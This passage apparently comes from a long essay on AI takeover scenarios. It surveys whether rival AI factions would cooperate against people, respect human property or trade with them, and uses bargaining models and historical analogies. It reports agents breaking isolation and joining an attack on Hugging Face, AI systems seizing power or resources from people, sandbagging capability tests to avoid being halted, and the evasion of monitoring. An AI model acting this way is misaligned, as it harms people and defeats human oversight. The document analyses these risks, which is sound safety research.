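Some AI agents have cooperated on a large scale outside experiments designed to study cooperation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the others.

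The agents all came from one developer, so the incident is evidence about cooperation among similar AI systems, not among rivals. They also had little to compete over, because each was trying to pass its own test and one agent's success didn't make another's failure more likely. By the definition used earlier, the 700 attackers might count as a single AI faction while they worked towards the same end. The incident therefore makes it more plausible that a faction with many copies could organise itself without permission, but it doesn't show that several factions would cooperate.

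### From set tasks to a struggle for power

These experiments can reveal a model's dispositions, such as whether it returns favours or breaks a deal when it can't be punished. But a disposition may depend on instructions that last only as long as the task. Keppo and colleagues made agents collude less by telling them to care only about the present. A model that starts a price cartel because it was prompted to make money may not have that goal once the simulation ends.

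People need to know how AI systems would behave if they had lasting goals and could gain or lose real power. Such a system might be more careful about whom it trusted, since one mistake could destroy it. It might also cooperate reliably for years to build a reputation, then betray its partners when the prize was large enough. Gemini 3 Pro's results in a ten-round game show that a model is capable of this pattern, but such a game can't show how large a prize would tempt it.

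Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In the replication of the shutdown study, smaller models in the Qwen3.5 family generally protected their colleagues more than larger ones did, possibly because the smaller models were less aware of being tested. If so, the larger models' better behaviour might not carry over to situations they believed were real.

None of these experiments has three parties with people as the weakest. Customers in the pricing simulations are a weak third party, but they can't negotiate with the sellers or side with one against another. Potter and colleagues have run tests in which a model must choose between an AI colleague and a human partner. Those tests come closer, but they lack two competing AI factions that must each anticipate the other's actions.

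A more direct experiment could use the example in which people have 10 units of power and two AI factions have 44 and 46. A human player would control the 10 units, models from two different developers would each control a faction, and all three could send messages and form alliances. Repeating the game would show how often the weaker model refuses to help eliminate the human, as the theory predicts, and whether the stronger model can persuade it to help.

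## Whether AI systems would respect human property to protect their own

AI systems that trade with each other will need rules about who owns what, and people could own property under the same rules. Some writers expect this to protect people even after they become too weak to defend their property, because each AI system would leave it alone out of worry that its own could be taken next.

Hanson makes an early version of this argument in "Prefer Law to Values". He compares living among machines that far surpass people with choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mainly need their new neighbours to obey laws that protect property. If the machines use the same laws to keep the peace among themselves, they have a selfish reason to keep those laws working.

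Assadi wants the law to give AI systems a stake of this kind. On AXRP, he said that AI systems with lasting goals should be able to refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and own land or shares. An AI system with savings would have something to lose if property became insecure. He doesn't assume that AI systems would need human labour, and people could live entirely on rent and dividends. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies, so he has a commercial interest in AI development continuing.

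### Why nobody robs Alaska

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. Assadi thinks other Americans don't do this partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because property owners everywhere would wonder whether they were next. Seizing the property would also leave less to buy, since people who expect to be robbed stop working and investing.

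He also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took peasants' crops and banned private trade. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, though the First World War and the civil war caused some of the decline.

Neither example closely matches the case of humans who own property alongside AI systems. Nobody has tried to rob Alaska, so it's hard to tell how much of the restraint comes from fear and how much from affection or habit. Oregonians can also easily imagine their state being next, because the two states are so alike. The Bolsheviks robbed the people who grew the food and ran the factories. If human owners did no work, robbing them would reduce output only if it frightened the AI systems doing the work.

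### When robbery would pay

Suppose three AI systems own 30 units each and people own 10. If the AI systems take the human share and split it, each has 33.3 units. But taking it may also make each more likely to lose everything later. If that risk rises from zero to 5%, each can expect to keep 95% of 33.3 units, or about 31.7, which is still more than 30. If it rises above 10%, each can expect to keep less than 30 and would have done better to leave people alone.

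The threshold depends on how much people own:

| People own | Each AI system owns | Each gains by robbing people | Robbery pays if it adds less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 23.3 | 70 points of risk |
| 10 | 30 | 3.3 | 10 points of risk |
| 1 | 33 | 0.3 | 1 point of risk |

When the AI systems are equally rich, the threshold equals people's share of all property, whether there are three systems or thirty. Fear of being robbed next therefore protects people best when they own very little. Assadi expects AI systems to end up with most property because they will earn more than people and invest their earnings. If people kept 1% of a much richer world, they could still live well, and robbing them would hardly be worth a small risk.

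But people own nearly everything today. If AI systems became strong enough to take that property while people still held 70 units out of 100, each system would accept an enormous risk to get its share. During that period, people would need another protection, such as the ability to shut the AI systems down.

Robbing people could also reduce the value of the AI systems' other property. If frightened AI systems worked and invested less, and everything lost 5% of its value, the threshold in the first example would fall from 10 points to about 5. If everything lost 10%, the AI systems would gain nothing by robbing people, even if it carried no risk.

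An AI system deciding whether to rob people should count only the risk that the robbery adds to its own property. If it expects to be robbed anyway, it has little reason to hold back. If two of the three systems have already decided to rob people, refusing would lose the third 3.3 units without saving the rule against taking property. All three might prefer that property stay safe, yet rob people because each expects the others to.

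Assadi therefore describes secure property as a focal point, something each party respects because it expects the others to. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, worried that a few small thefts could destroy that expectation. He imagined that each AI system had a 0.5% chance of stealing from people, and that after one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. The chance that at least one would steal is about 1.5% with three independent systems and 39% with a hundred. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but replied that AI systems might police one another because a thief would endanger them all.

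### What would make the theft a precedent

The added risk depends on what AI systems would conclude from the robbery of people. Assadi imagines a world with people at the bottom and three kinds of AI system above them: A, B and C, from least to most capable. Suppose the AI systems rob people because people no longer do useful work. The A systems may be useful now, but they can expect better models to replace them, which would leave them in the same position as people, with savings and no job. A rule that only those who do useful work may keep their property therefore threatens every AI system that will one day be obsolete.

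Even if the C systems were sure that nobody could ever rob them, they could still lose by robbing people, because this might frighten the A and B systems into striking or demanding higher pay. Suppose the C systems pay the A and B systems 40 units a year, and people own 10 units in total. If the A and B systems ask for 5% more because their savings no longer seem safe, the C systems pay an extra 2 units a year. Within five years, the extra pay cancels everything they gained from the robbery.

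Filan objected that the C systems could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Americans who conquered Alaska couldn't fill it with copies of themselves, so AI systems might have more reason to conquer. Assadi answered that the weaker systems could wreck their own data centres first. He also thinks an economy might always need small, cheap AI systems for repetitive jobs, in which case the C systems would have to replace the ones they had destroyed.

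But AI systems might rob people under a rule that threatened none of them, such as a rule that only software may own property. An obsolete A system would still be software, so it could let people be robbed without expecting to be robbed next. In the first example, if the robbery added only 1 point to each system's risk, each would expect to keep about 33 units instead of 30.

Assadi lists three property rules that could replace the present one: property only for a single superintelligence, only for those with superhuman skill at coordinating, or only for AI systems. He accepts that his argument fails if AI systems would gain more than they would lose by switching to one of these.

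### Hens and mice

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems could easily respect one another's property while ignoring people's. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from his hen doesn't conclude that the farmer would steal from a neighbour. In the same way, an AI system that robbed people could keep the trust of other AI systems. If they could also inspect its mind, they could check whether it would rob them too, instead of guessing from how it treated people.

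Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say when or how this arrangement would end, but they expect the humans to eventually hold almost all the power.

The humans might not have to break the law to do this. They could choose which options to write on the board, or decide for themselves what counted as benefiting the mice. Similarly, AI managers could run people's companies and pay themselves most of the profits while people still held the shares. People would then lose most of the benefit of their property without any AI system committing a theft that frightened the others.

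Assadi replies that people don't trade with most animals because animals can't understand an offer. He suggests, borrowing an example from the researcher Katja Grace, that we would gladly pay ants to clean pipes if we could explain the job to them. People can already understand offers from AI systems. He adds that a single legal system often covers parties that differ greatly in sophistication. Amazon is far better organised than someone who sells ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't seize the seller's stock.

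But Amazon is subject to police and courts that are stronger than it is. AI systems strong enough to overrule every court would not be, so we can learn little about them from this comparison unless they keep one another in check.

Assadi also thinks farmers are a poor guide because most of them have never expected anything to treat them as they treat hens, whereas AI systems would know that more capable ones were coming. Filan pointed out that people who work on AI risk expect AI systems to surpass them, yet most still eat meat. This is weak evidence, since one person's diet is unlikely to affect how a future AI system behaves. But it suggests that expecting to be surpassed may not be enough to change how someone treats those less powerful than them.

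### Property rules under slavery

American slavery is a harder case for the argument because its victims were people, who could understand contracts and laws. Courts in the slave states protected owners' land, enforced their debts and upheld their wills, but treated enslaved people as property and generally didn't let them own anything. In Dred Scott v. Sandford (1857), the Supreme Court used the Constitution's protection of property to strike down a ban on slavery in some western territories.

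White slave owners could rob a whole group for generations without making their own property unsafe, because the law assigned rights by ancestry and they knew they were in the protected group. Slavery ended because of the Civil War, not because owners feared being enslaved next.

Abraham Lincoln tried to give slaveholders that fear. In a private note usually dated to about 1854, he wrote that if lighter skin gave a person the right to enslave someone, a slaveholder should expect to be enslaved by the first person he met with lighter skin than his own. If greater intelligence gave that right, he should expect the same from the first person he met who was more intelligent. Lincoln's argument is close to Assadi's about the A systems. It had little effect on slaveholders because the rule they lived under didn't compare individuals in this way, so a white man who met a more intelligent one was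 in no danger of enslavement.

A rule that allowed taking property from the less capable would threaten many AI systems, because nearly all of them would eventually meet a more capable one, but they might all be safe under a rule that applied only to human property.

### Whether the line would stay in place

Groups that feel safe can be wrong about who will be targeted next. Assadi gives the example of Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians with recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. An AI system that agreed to rob people might likewise find that the next rule denied protection to AI systems above a certain age, or to those that a particular company had built.

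Free Black Americans had good reason to fear such changes. In 1859, Arkansas ordered its free Black residents to leave the state or face enslavement. But the danger was to people whose rights were already least secure, and white landowners did not share it. If AI systems followed this pattern, the weakest might defend people's property, but the strongest would see no need to. People's safety would then depend on how much the strongest relied on the weakest.

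Some future beings may be hard to classify as human or AI. A computer might run a detailed copy of a human brain, which Filan said he would still consider human. People might also upgrade their minds until they could keep up with AI systems. The copied brain would keep its property under a rule that only software may own property but lose it under a rule against human owners, even though it ran on the same kind of computer as the AI systems.

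Shared businesses would also make it harder to take human property without AI systems losing money. Suppose people own 60% of a power company and AI systems own the rest. An AI system that had lent money to the human shareholders might never get it back if they lost their shares. AI systems with many such ties would have more to lose by robbing people. But whoever seized the shares could compensate the lenders, or give the shares to the company's AI shareholders to win their support.

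A blurred distinction between groups can also last if somebody makes a rule for the doubtful cases. In 1662, Virginia settled the position of children with one free and one enslaved parent by giving every child the mother's status, and slavery continued there for another two centuries. AI systems could make a similar rule for copied brains and mixed companies if the property at stake were worth the effort.

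Assadi thinks the way people treat AI systems could affect which division between sides seems natural. If the law treats every AI system as property, they all have the same grievance against people. He points out that slave revolts have led to indiscriminate killing, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the deaths of the remaining French. If some AI systems owned businesses with human partners, they might side with those partners against other groups of AI systems and people.

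### Assadi's conditions

The argument works only if many kinds of AI system, at different levels of ability, become part of the human economy before any of them can do without it. Assadi expects this because AI systems' skills develop less evenly than people's tend to. A system can be better than nearly everyone at mathematics and still fail at simple practical tasks. He therefore expects that AI systems will have to work with people for a long time, and that they will build up property under human laws while they do.

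The argument also depends on AI systems remaining imperfect at coordinating. As Dai pointed out, AI systems able to merge would need no laws among themselves. Assadi doubts they will ever coordinate that well. Rivals might jointly build an AI system to enforce their agreements, but one of them could hide a flaw in it, and less capable systems might be unable to inspect it. These weaker systems would then find it as hard as people would to join such a deal, and would have more reason to want rules that protected everyone.

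The argument would fail if a single AI system rapidly overtook everyone else, because that system could take everything without needing anybody's trust. Assadi gives a 5–10% chance of a runaway process in which AI software keeps improving itself. Based on past data, he gives about even odds that each round of software research makes enough progress to speed up the next. His estimate for a runaway process is lower because past gains came while researchers were also getting more chips and data, and a runaway process would be too quick for anyone to build many new chips.

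On AXRP, he also thought that one AI system rising slowly, or 20 rising quickly together, would be more dangerous than many rising slowly but less dangerous than one rising quickly. His personal estimate of the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement was roughly 5–10% if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

Even if he is right, some people would lose property. He expects wars and revolutions to continue among states that contain both people and AI systems. He claims these conflicts would resemble past human ones, in which the winners rarely took everything from everyone on the losing side.

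### Giving AI systems a reason to trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AI systems to own property, but for a different reason. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that AI systems could gain more from trading with people than from robbing them.

They begin with current law, under which an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If the system's goals differ from the company's, the company will want to retrain or replace it. As in Saklakov's model, the AI system then has a reason to seize power, and people have a reason to act first. In each cell of the table, the first number is what AI systems get and the second is what people get.

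| | People leave AI systems alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems leave people alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **AI systems attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

An attack by people can mean shutting an AI system down or changing its goals. People and the AI system are in another prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000, though each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

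Threatening AI systems with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect people to shut them down. A ban on deleting them might help in some cases. Suppose people could make an AI system work for them but not delete it, and the two sides had 5,000 units to share. People could leave the AI system 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. But if there were only 3,999 units to share, no split could satisfy both sides. The AI system might also expect people to break their promise and take back its share later, since they would gain by doing so.

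Salib and Goldstein propose contracts, which can make both sides better off. In their example, a buyer and a seller each get 3 if both keep a bargain and 1 if neither does. Without a court, someone who cheats an honest partner gets 5 and the partner gets nothing, so both cheat. If a court can make the cheat pay damages, cheating brings only 2, and both do better by keeping the bargain. AI systems would need property rights to keep what they earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged them or their belongings.

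A contract between people and AI systems not to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attacker could destroy the court that would enforce it. But a court could enforce a small contract, such as one that gave an AI system computing time in return for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to an AI system, 1,667 trades bring it more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. The same is true for people, so peace becomes the best outcome for both.

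Peace is still not guaranteed. If either side expects an attack, it does better to attack too, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters do best by working together but each needs to know that the others will turn up. They think passing the law would itself help, because it would show AI systems that people intended to cooperate.

The 1,667 figure also assumes that later trades are worth as much as the first. Salib and Goldstein write that an impatient party would generally just need more trades, but more trades are not always enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. A 0.1% chance that people end the relationship after each trade would have the same effect. AI systems would therefore have to be fairly patient and expect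 people to keep their side of the arrangement for a long time.

Salib and Goldstein admit that rights would not restrain an AI system that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself, or one that no longer benefited from trading with people. Rights could also make a moderately powerful AI system rich enough to become that strong. They suggest forbidding AI systems to buy weapons or improve themselves without human oversight, and requiring them to report how they use their computing power. They would also deny AI systems a right to copy themselves freely, because a large population of cooperating copies might no longer have enough reason to stay at peace with people.

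### When AI systems can trade with each other

Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player. They think this could be accurate at first, if the earliest system to match human abilities ran as many copies with the same goals. With several rival systems, an attack on people would no longer end all trade, because the AI systems could keep trading with each other.

Suppose two AI systems trade with people and with each other. They could attack people together and split the gain of 5,000, taking 2,500 each. If people supply things that neither AI system can get elsewhere, and each trade with people is worth 3 to an AI system, peace is worth more than the attack after 834 trades. But if either system could buy nearly the same things from the other, each trade with people might add only 0.1. Peace would then be worth more than the attack only after more than 25,000 trades.

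Robbing people could also damage the trade between the two AI systems. Suppose each became wary of the other and spent 1 unit per trade on extra guards and guarantees. Each system would then lose 1.1 units per round of trade because of the attack, and peace would be worth more than the attack after about 2,300 rounds. Most of that loss would come from the AI systems' distrust of each other rather than from losing people as customers. Assadi's argument for people's safety could therefore still hold after people had become almost useless as trading partners, provided that the AI systems saw the robbery as a precedent. If they saw it as an exception, they would not spend the extra unit.

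A single AI system might also attack people without its rival's help. The rival would lose its trade with people and gain nothing, so it would have a reason to warn or defend them. The attacker could offer the rival half of the proceeds to stay silent, but the rival would accept only if it trusted the attacker to pay.

Contract rights would give AI systems a reason to keep trading with people, but they could also make it easier for the systems to trust each other. No human court would enforce an agreement to rob people, but two AI systems could use lawful contracts to lend to each other and own companies together, and each could learn over many years that the other kept its word.

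AI systems might also stop using human courts for their own disputes. Companies already send many commercial disputes to private arbitrators, and AI systems might want decisions in seconds from a judge that could follow their reasoning. Hanson's argument works only if AI systems depend on the same law that protects people. If they had a separate system that protected only their own property, they could let human courts fail without risking it.

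## What people could offer rival AI systems

If AI systems had their own courts and no longer cared what happened to human property, people would need something else to bargain with. An AI faction competing with others might want people to repair its power lines or let it use a port. It might want a government to recognise its claim to a country's data centres, or an army to guard them. It might also pay people who could do it serious damage to stay out of a fight.

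An AI faction will trade with people only while they offer something it can't get more easily elsewhere. A faction that builds its own repair robots no longer needs human electricians, but human missiles may still threaten it. People could therefore lose one kind of leverage years before they lose another.

### Strong enough to rule, but still in need of people

Bales gives two reasons an AI system might seek power over people. People could work for it, and if left free they might shut it down or build a competitor. Both reasons apply only in a middle range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A system below that range is too weak to control people, while one above it gains little by giving them orders because it can do the work better itself and has little to fear from them.

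In this range, AI systems have the strongest motive to dominate people, so the name is misleading if it suggests that the range is just right for people. People also have the most to bargain with here, since whatever makes them worth controlling also makes them worth hiring. Above the range, an AI system might not bother to give people orders, but it could still take their farmland, because it wouldn't need their labour or obedience to do so.

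Bales isn't sure that the range exists, since any AI system able to control people might already be too capable to need them. But if abilities grow gradually, some systems should pass through it. A system with uneven skills could also be in the range, for example if it could break into any computer but couldn't repair a turbine. It might stop controlling people once it no longer needed them, particularly if its goals were modest.

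Even in this range, an AI system might prefer hiring people to forcing them. If it used force, people would probably fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled. These might be weaker than the attacker, but they would narrow the gap, and the attacker's rivals might also help. Suppose an AI system would gain 20 units by seizing a shipyard and making its workers work unpaid, but would lose 100 if the attempt failed. It should attack only if its chance of success is above about 83%. If that chance is 90% against people alone and 80% when a rival helps them, the rival's help makes paying wages the better choice.

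But the rival could also take people's place as a trading partner. Bales cites Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), who found that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, but trade with many countries can raise it because each country depends less on any one partner. He suggests trade might therefore do most to keep the peace if there were only one advanced AI system.

### Four cases of an AI system that wants human output

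In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) works out how much this kind of leverage would be worth in four cases, each of which weakens people's position. He imagines an AI system that is far more capable than any person, does not care about human welfare and wants to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can buy it or steal it.

In the first case, people can punish theft, perhaps by cutting the AI system's electricity or computing power. Punishment would leave it worse off than buying the zinc, so it will buy the zinc if it expects people to act. They will act only if they would lose less by acting than by letting the theft go. Suppose they would lose 6 units by recovering stolen zinc and punishing the thief. They will respond to a theft of 10 units, so the AI system won't attempt one, but it can safely steal 5 units.

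In the second case, the AI system is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong rivals control the neighbouring areas. If it takes everything, people move part of their zinc production to a rival's area and never bring it back. It can avoid this by taking only some of the zinc each year, which Thompson calls skimming. It skims if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Here *S* is what an AI system gets in the year it takes everything, *s* is what it gets in each later year, and *T* is what it gets every year by skimming. The discount factor *δ* is higher for a more patient AI system, as in Saklakov's model. Suppose the system can either steal 10 units this year and 1 unit in each later year, or skim 3 units every year. It does better to skim if it values a unit next year at 78% or more of a unit this year.

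Competition can also reduce how much an AI system takes from people. If a neighbouring system takes 30% of what people produce and moving costs them another 10%, the local one can take up to 40% before they leave. If the neighbour cuts its share to 20%, the local one can take only up to 30%. Thompson describes this as a market for theft, in which AI systems compete by taking less.

But he assumes that the neighbour takes less than everything and doesn't derive this from his model. He suggests that the neighbour might want less zinc or be more benevolent. People also have to be able to move their production, which is hard with a mine. If the AI systems agree not to compete for people, moving doesn't help.

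In Thompson's third case, people have nowhere to go, and one AI system controls everything they produce. If it takes all the zinc, people have little reason to mine more, so the AI system's later income falls. A patient AI system will therefore tax people but leave them enough to keep working. This depends on the same condition as before, except that the AI system would lose income because people stopped producing rather than because they left.

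A rival makes the most difference when the AI system is impatient. Suppose people lose 3 units a year under either skimming or taxation, 10 in a year when the AI system takes everything, and 4 a year after moving to a rival's area. Over ten years, they lose 30 units with a patient AI system, whether or not there is a rival. With an impatient one, they lose 46 if they can move after the first year and 100 if they can't.

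Thompson expects such an AI system to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers favour giving AI systems short-term goals so that they have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because an AI system with short-term goals that was already powerful would have less reason to leave people anything.

Rivals can give people somewhere to go, but they could also make the AI system ruling those people act as if it were short-sighted. In the example above, a system that values next year's unit at 95% of this year's would skim. If it also had a 20% chance each year of losing its territory to a rival, it would in effect value next year's unit at only 76% of this year's, and would take everything at once.

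Thompson's last case is an extreme version of this. Many AI systems might have such weak claims to the same zinc that each expects only one chance to take it. People can then mine just enough for their own use, so that there is little to steal. An AI system that wants more has to pay in advance. If trading for zinc is worth 10 units to it and leaving people alone is worth 8, it will pay as long as the delay in getting the zinc reduces the value of the trade by no more than a fifth.

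This works only if the AI system can't force people to mine. The advance also has to be something people use up, such as food. Otherwise, the AI system could take it back along with the zinc. Thompson considers slavery in his conclusion and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output. People enslaved this way might avoid some of what Bales calls incapacitation, but they would suffer an extreme form of domination.

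He concludes that AI systems would take everything only if they were impatient and people could neither punish them nor leave. But in all four cases, the AI system wants something that people produce. He also considers an AI system that wants nothing people produce but whose pollution harms people, and suggests that people could pay it to pollute less. To do that, people would have to find something it wanted, which is the original difficulty.

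Thompson expects human output to keep its value because of comparative advantage. An AI system might be better than people at mining zinc but leave the mining to them, because it could do something far more valuable with its computing power. However, people need land and energy. If the resources that support one miner could run a robot that digs three times as much, the AI system would gain by replacing the miner.

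### When AI systems need people less

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks what happens as AI systems become able to do without people. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be without each other. For people, Mohseni takes this to mean better off than they were before AI.

In Mohseni's model, people and AI bargain over how to divide a fixed stock of resources. AI is fully productive only if people get enough to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Otherwise it produces a fraction *θ* of what it could. *θ* measures AI's independence, from 0 (it can produce nothing without people) to 1 (it doesn't need them). AI also makes the resources people hold more productive, so people need fewer of them to live as well as before. In his worked example, a third of all resources is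 enough.

Theorem 1 concerns AI that doesn't care about people. Human cooperation adds a fraction 1 − *θ* to its output, where *θ* is how independent it is of people, so it will give them at most that fraction of the resources. If it is 50% independent, it could give them up to half, which is more than the third they need. If it is 80% independent, it will give them no more than a fifth, leaving them worse off than before AI. Making AI more capable doesn't change these limits unless it also makes AI more independent.

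People can get more by threatening to do damage. If a breakdown in bargaining would cost AI a fraction *γ* of its full output, people can stay better off than before AI only if

(1 − *θ*) + *γ* > the share of resources people need

AI that is 80% independent and could lose 20% of its output to human attacks might therefore give people up to 40% of the resources. This is no longer mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people didn't exist, but people would still be safe. The threat weakens as AI's output grows, though. If people can destroy 20 units, they threaten a fifth of the output when AI produces 100 units, but only a fiftieth when it produces 1,000.

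These limits are the most that people could get. If AI has much more bargaining power, it will pay them either just enough to keep them working or what they would have if bargaining broke down, whichever is more. In Mohseni's example, AI's independence and bargaining power grow together. People fall below their pre-AI standard when AI is about 34% independent, well before the limit of 67%.

Competition among AI systems can raise people's share of resources, but only up to a limit, which falls as the systems become more independent of people. Suppose two systems are bidding for human help, and people need 5% of the resources to keep working. If the systems are 50% independent of people, the bidding can raise people's share from 5% to 50%. If they are 95% independent, people's share stays at 5%. Thompson's market for theft would shrink in the same way, because AI systems have no reason to compete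 for zinc miners once they can mine zinc just as cheaply themselves.

If several groups of people can supply what AI needs, they undercut each other until none gets more than it would have without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls something AI depends on, such as computing hardware. Even if AI doesn't care about this elite, they stay better off than before AI until AI is 92% independent. Everyone else needs AI to care about them at a much lower level of independence. That gap comes from his assumptions that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. Still, an AI faction could plausibly seek a deal with a chipmaker and ignore everyone else.

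Mohseni assumes in his model that AI will need people less as it improves. He accepts that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI could keep depending on them. He and Thompson also use different standards. If an AI system took half of what people produce every year, Thompson would say that people had avoided catastrophe, but Mohseni would say that mutualism had failed if they were poorer than before AI.

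Thompson also argues that patience stops an AI system from taking everything, while Mohseni argues that it gives the system bargaining power, because a patient system can hold out for better terms. Both effects could occur together. A patient system could keep people productive while giving them as little as it can in return.

### Acting while people still have leverage

Theorem 5 covers the period when people can still stop AI from becoming more capable and independent. They will stop it if they expect to be worse off otherwise. Suppose people now get 60 units and AI gets 40. Further development would raise the total to 1,000, but it would leave people so weak that AI would give them only 30. People would therefore halt development, even though both sides would be better off if it continued and people got 100 units and AI got 900. AI could prevent the halt if it could make a binding commitment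 now to give people the 100 units.

A moderately aligned AI system doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Mohseni calculated how often people would halt when both sides could have gained by continuing. People halted in 65% of the situations he tested if AI didn't care about them at all, in 86% if its alignment was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in none once alignment reached 0.998. Moderate alignment can make halting more common because it improves the deal people already have, so they have more to lose by continuing. These percentages depend on the situations Mohseni chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely a halt is.

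People also have to know when to halt an AI system. If they stop every system that tests as highly capable, capable systems have a reason to do badly on the tests, including well-meaning ones if they value being allowed to continue.

Rivalry makes it harder to keep AI systems aligned. If each system grows in proportion to the resources it keeps, one that leaves people 10% of its resources grows more slowly than one that leaves them nothing, and the second kind takes over unless something holds it back. Mohseni also finds that one generous AI system can't make up for the others. Those that give less keep growing, until people are no better off than they were before AI.

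Theorem 7 gives the condition for stopping misaligned systems from spreading. The chance of detecting one, multiplied by the share of its resources that it then loses, must be at least the share that aligned systems leave to people. If aligned systems leave people 10%, and monitors detect half of the misaligned systems and take 30% from each one they detect, the average loss is 15%. That is more than the 10% that misaligned systems keep by giving people nothing. If the monitors detect only a fifth, the average loss is 6%, and misaligned systems spread.

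If the monitors come from the same AI population, they become less reliable as misaligned systems spread among them. Suppose they detect half of misaligned systems when nearly all the monitors are aligned. In that case, aligned systems will win if less than a third of the population is misaligned and lose if more is.

Developers also sanction misaligned AI systems when they retire them, and customers do so when they stop using them. Competition for customers can therefore favour aligned systems, as long as the customers are people who can tell which systems are misaligned.

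Mohseni advises people to use their leverage over AI systems while they still have it. They should measure how much AI systems depend on human labour, chips and power, as well as how capable the systems are. They should keep their ability to penalise AI systems, and set up binding agreements while they can still halt development. That decision shouldn't depend on capability tests alone. Monitors should come from outside the AI population they watch.

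### Invasive species and close contests

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare AI systems to an invasive species because developers design these systems to do what people do. A predator starves if it hunts its prey to extinction, but an invader that competes with a native species for the same niche doesn't depend on that species, which may dwindle or disappear. Bengio and colleagues expect a deal with an AI system bent on its own survival to last only until the system is able to take over.

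Mohseni gives the example of horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Competition among the farmers who owned these animals probably made the farmers buy tractors sooner.

People's ability to do damage might protect them for longer than their usefulness would. Bales suggests that if people had sufficiently destructive weapons that could survive a first attack, AI systems might leave them enough of Earth to live well, because taking it wouldn't be worth the risk of retaliation. Bengio and colleagues agree that peace is stable between two parties that can destroy each other, but point out that the peace ends if one finds a reliable way to destroy the other without being destroyed itself.

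People may need much less power than that if two AI factions are evenly matched. In the coalition models, a party too weak to defeat either of two rivals could still decide which of them won. Unlike native plants and horses, people can offer to take sides. Suppose each faction runs on 100 power stations, and people can disable three of either faction's stations. In Mohseni's model, this would be a minor threat, since it affects only 3% of a faction's power supply. But if the faction with more working stations would win a war, people could choose the winner.

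Having something to offer rival AI systems could also make people a target. Both factions might feel safer if neither could recruit people, so they might agree to destroy people's weapons before doing anything else.

People might also be poor negotiators. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers against each other. It offers to help one find local resources and to lead the other into a trap. But the two powers talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, and each soon works out what the tribe is doing. They use its offer as a bargaining chip in their other disputes, then make a deal at the tribe's expense. AI systems could similarly exchange thousands of proposals while people were still discussing their first.

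A reader of that essay replied that AI systems partly aligned with people might form a coalition, because concern for people would be the obvious thing for them to agree on. One of those systems could then negotiate on people's behalf.

A faction that won a war with human help would no longer need that help, so people might do better to prevent the war. In the power station example, people could promise to disable three stations belonging to whichever faction attacked first. If both factions believed this, each would expect to lose a war it started, and people would remain useful to both as long as the two stayed evenly matched.

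## What history shows about weak parties among strong rivals

Many real peoples have lived between competing powers stronger than themselves. Kokotajlo used their history to challenge Hanson's argument about law. In a comment on Dai's essay about merging AI systems, he imagined a Native American who reasons as Hanson does. The man tells his tribe to register as a nation and sign treaties, because he thinks the laws and balance of power that keep the peace among Europeans would then protect the tribe too.

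Kokotajlo thinks this man would have been "disastrously wrong". European powers were always fighting each other, yet they divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves fairly peacefully. He expects AI systems to do something similar, cutting people out of their deals even while at war with one another.

The man's advice would have been hopeless in the Great Lakes region in 1830. It would have made more sense in 1750, when several Native nations there relied on the balance of power among European empires, though they owed this more to furs and soldiers than to law.

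### Native American nations between European empires

The historians Adelman and Aron argued in *From Borderlands to Borders* (1999) that Native nations got better terms where empires competed for the same land. Around the Great Lakes, in the lower Missouri Valley and along the Rio Grande, competition among Britain, France and Spain let Native nations divert colonial powers from their original plans. Adelman and Aron reject the idea that frontiers differed only because colonisers came with different purposes. If they are right, the colonisers' goodwill would not have secured good treatment without a rival empire nearby.

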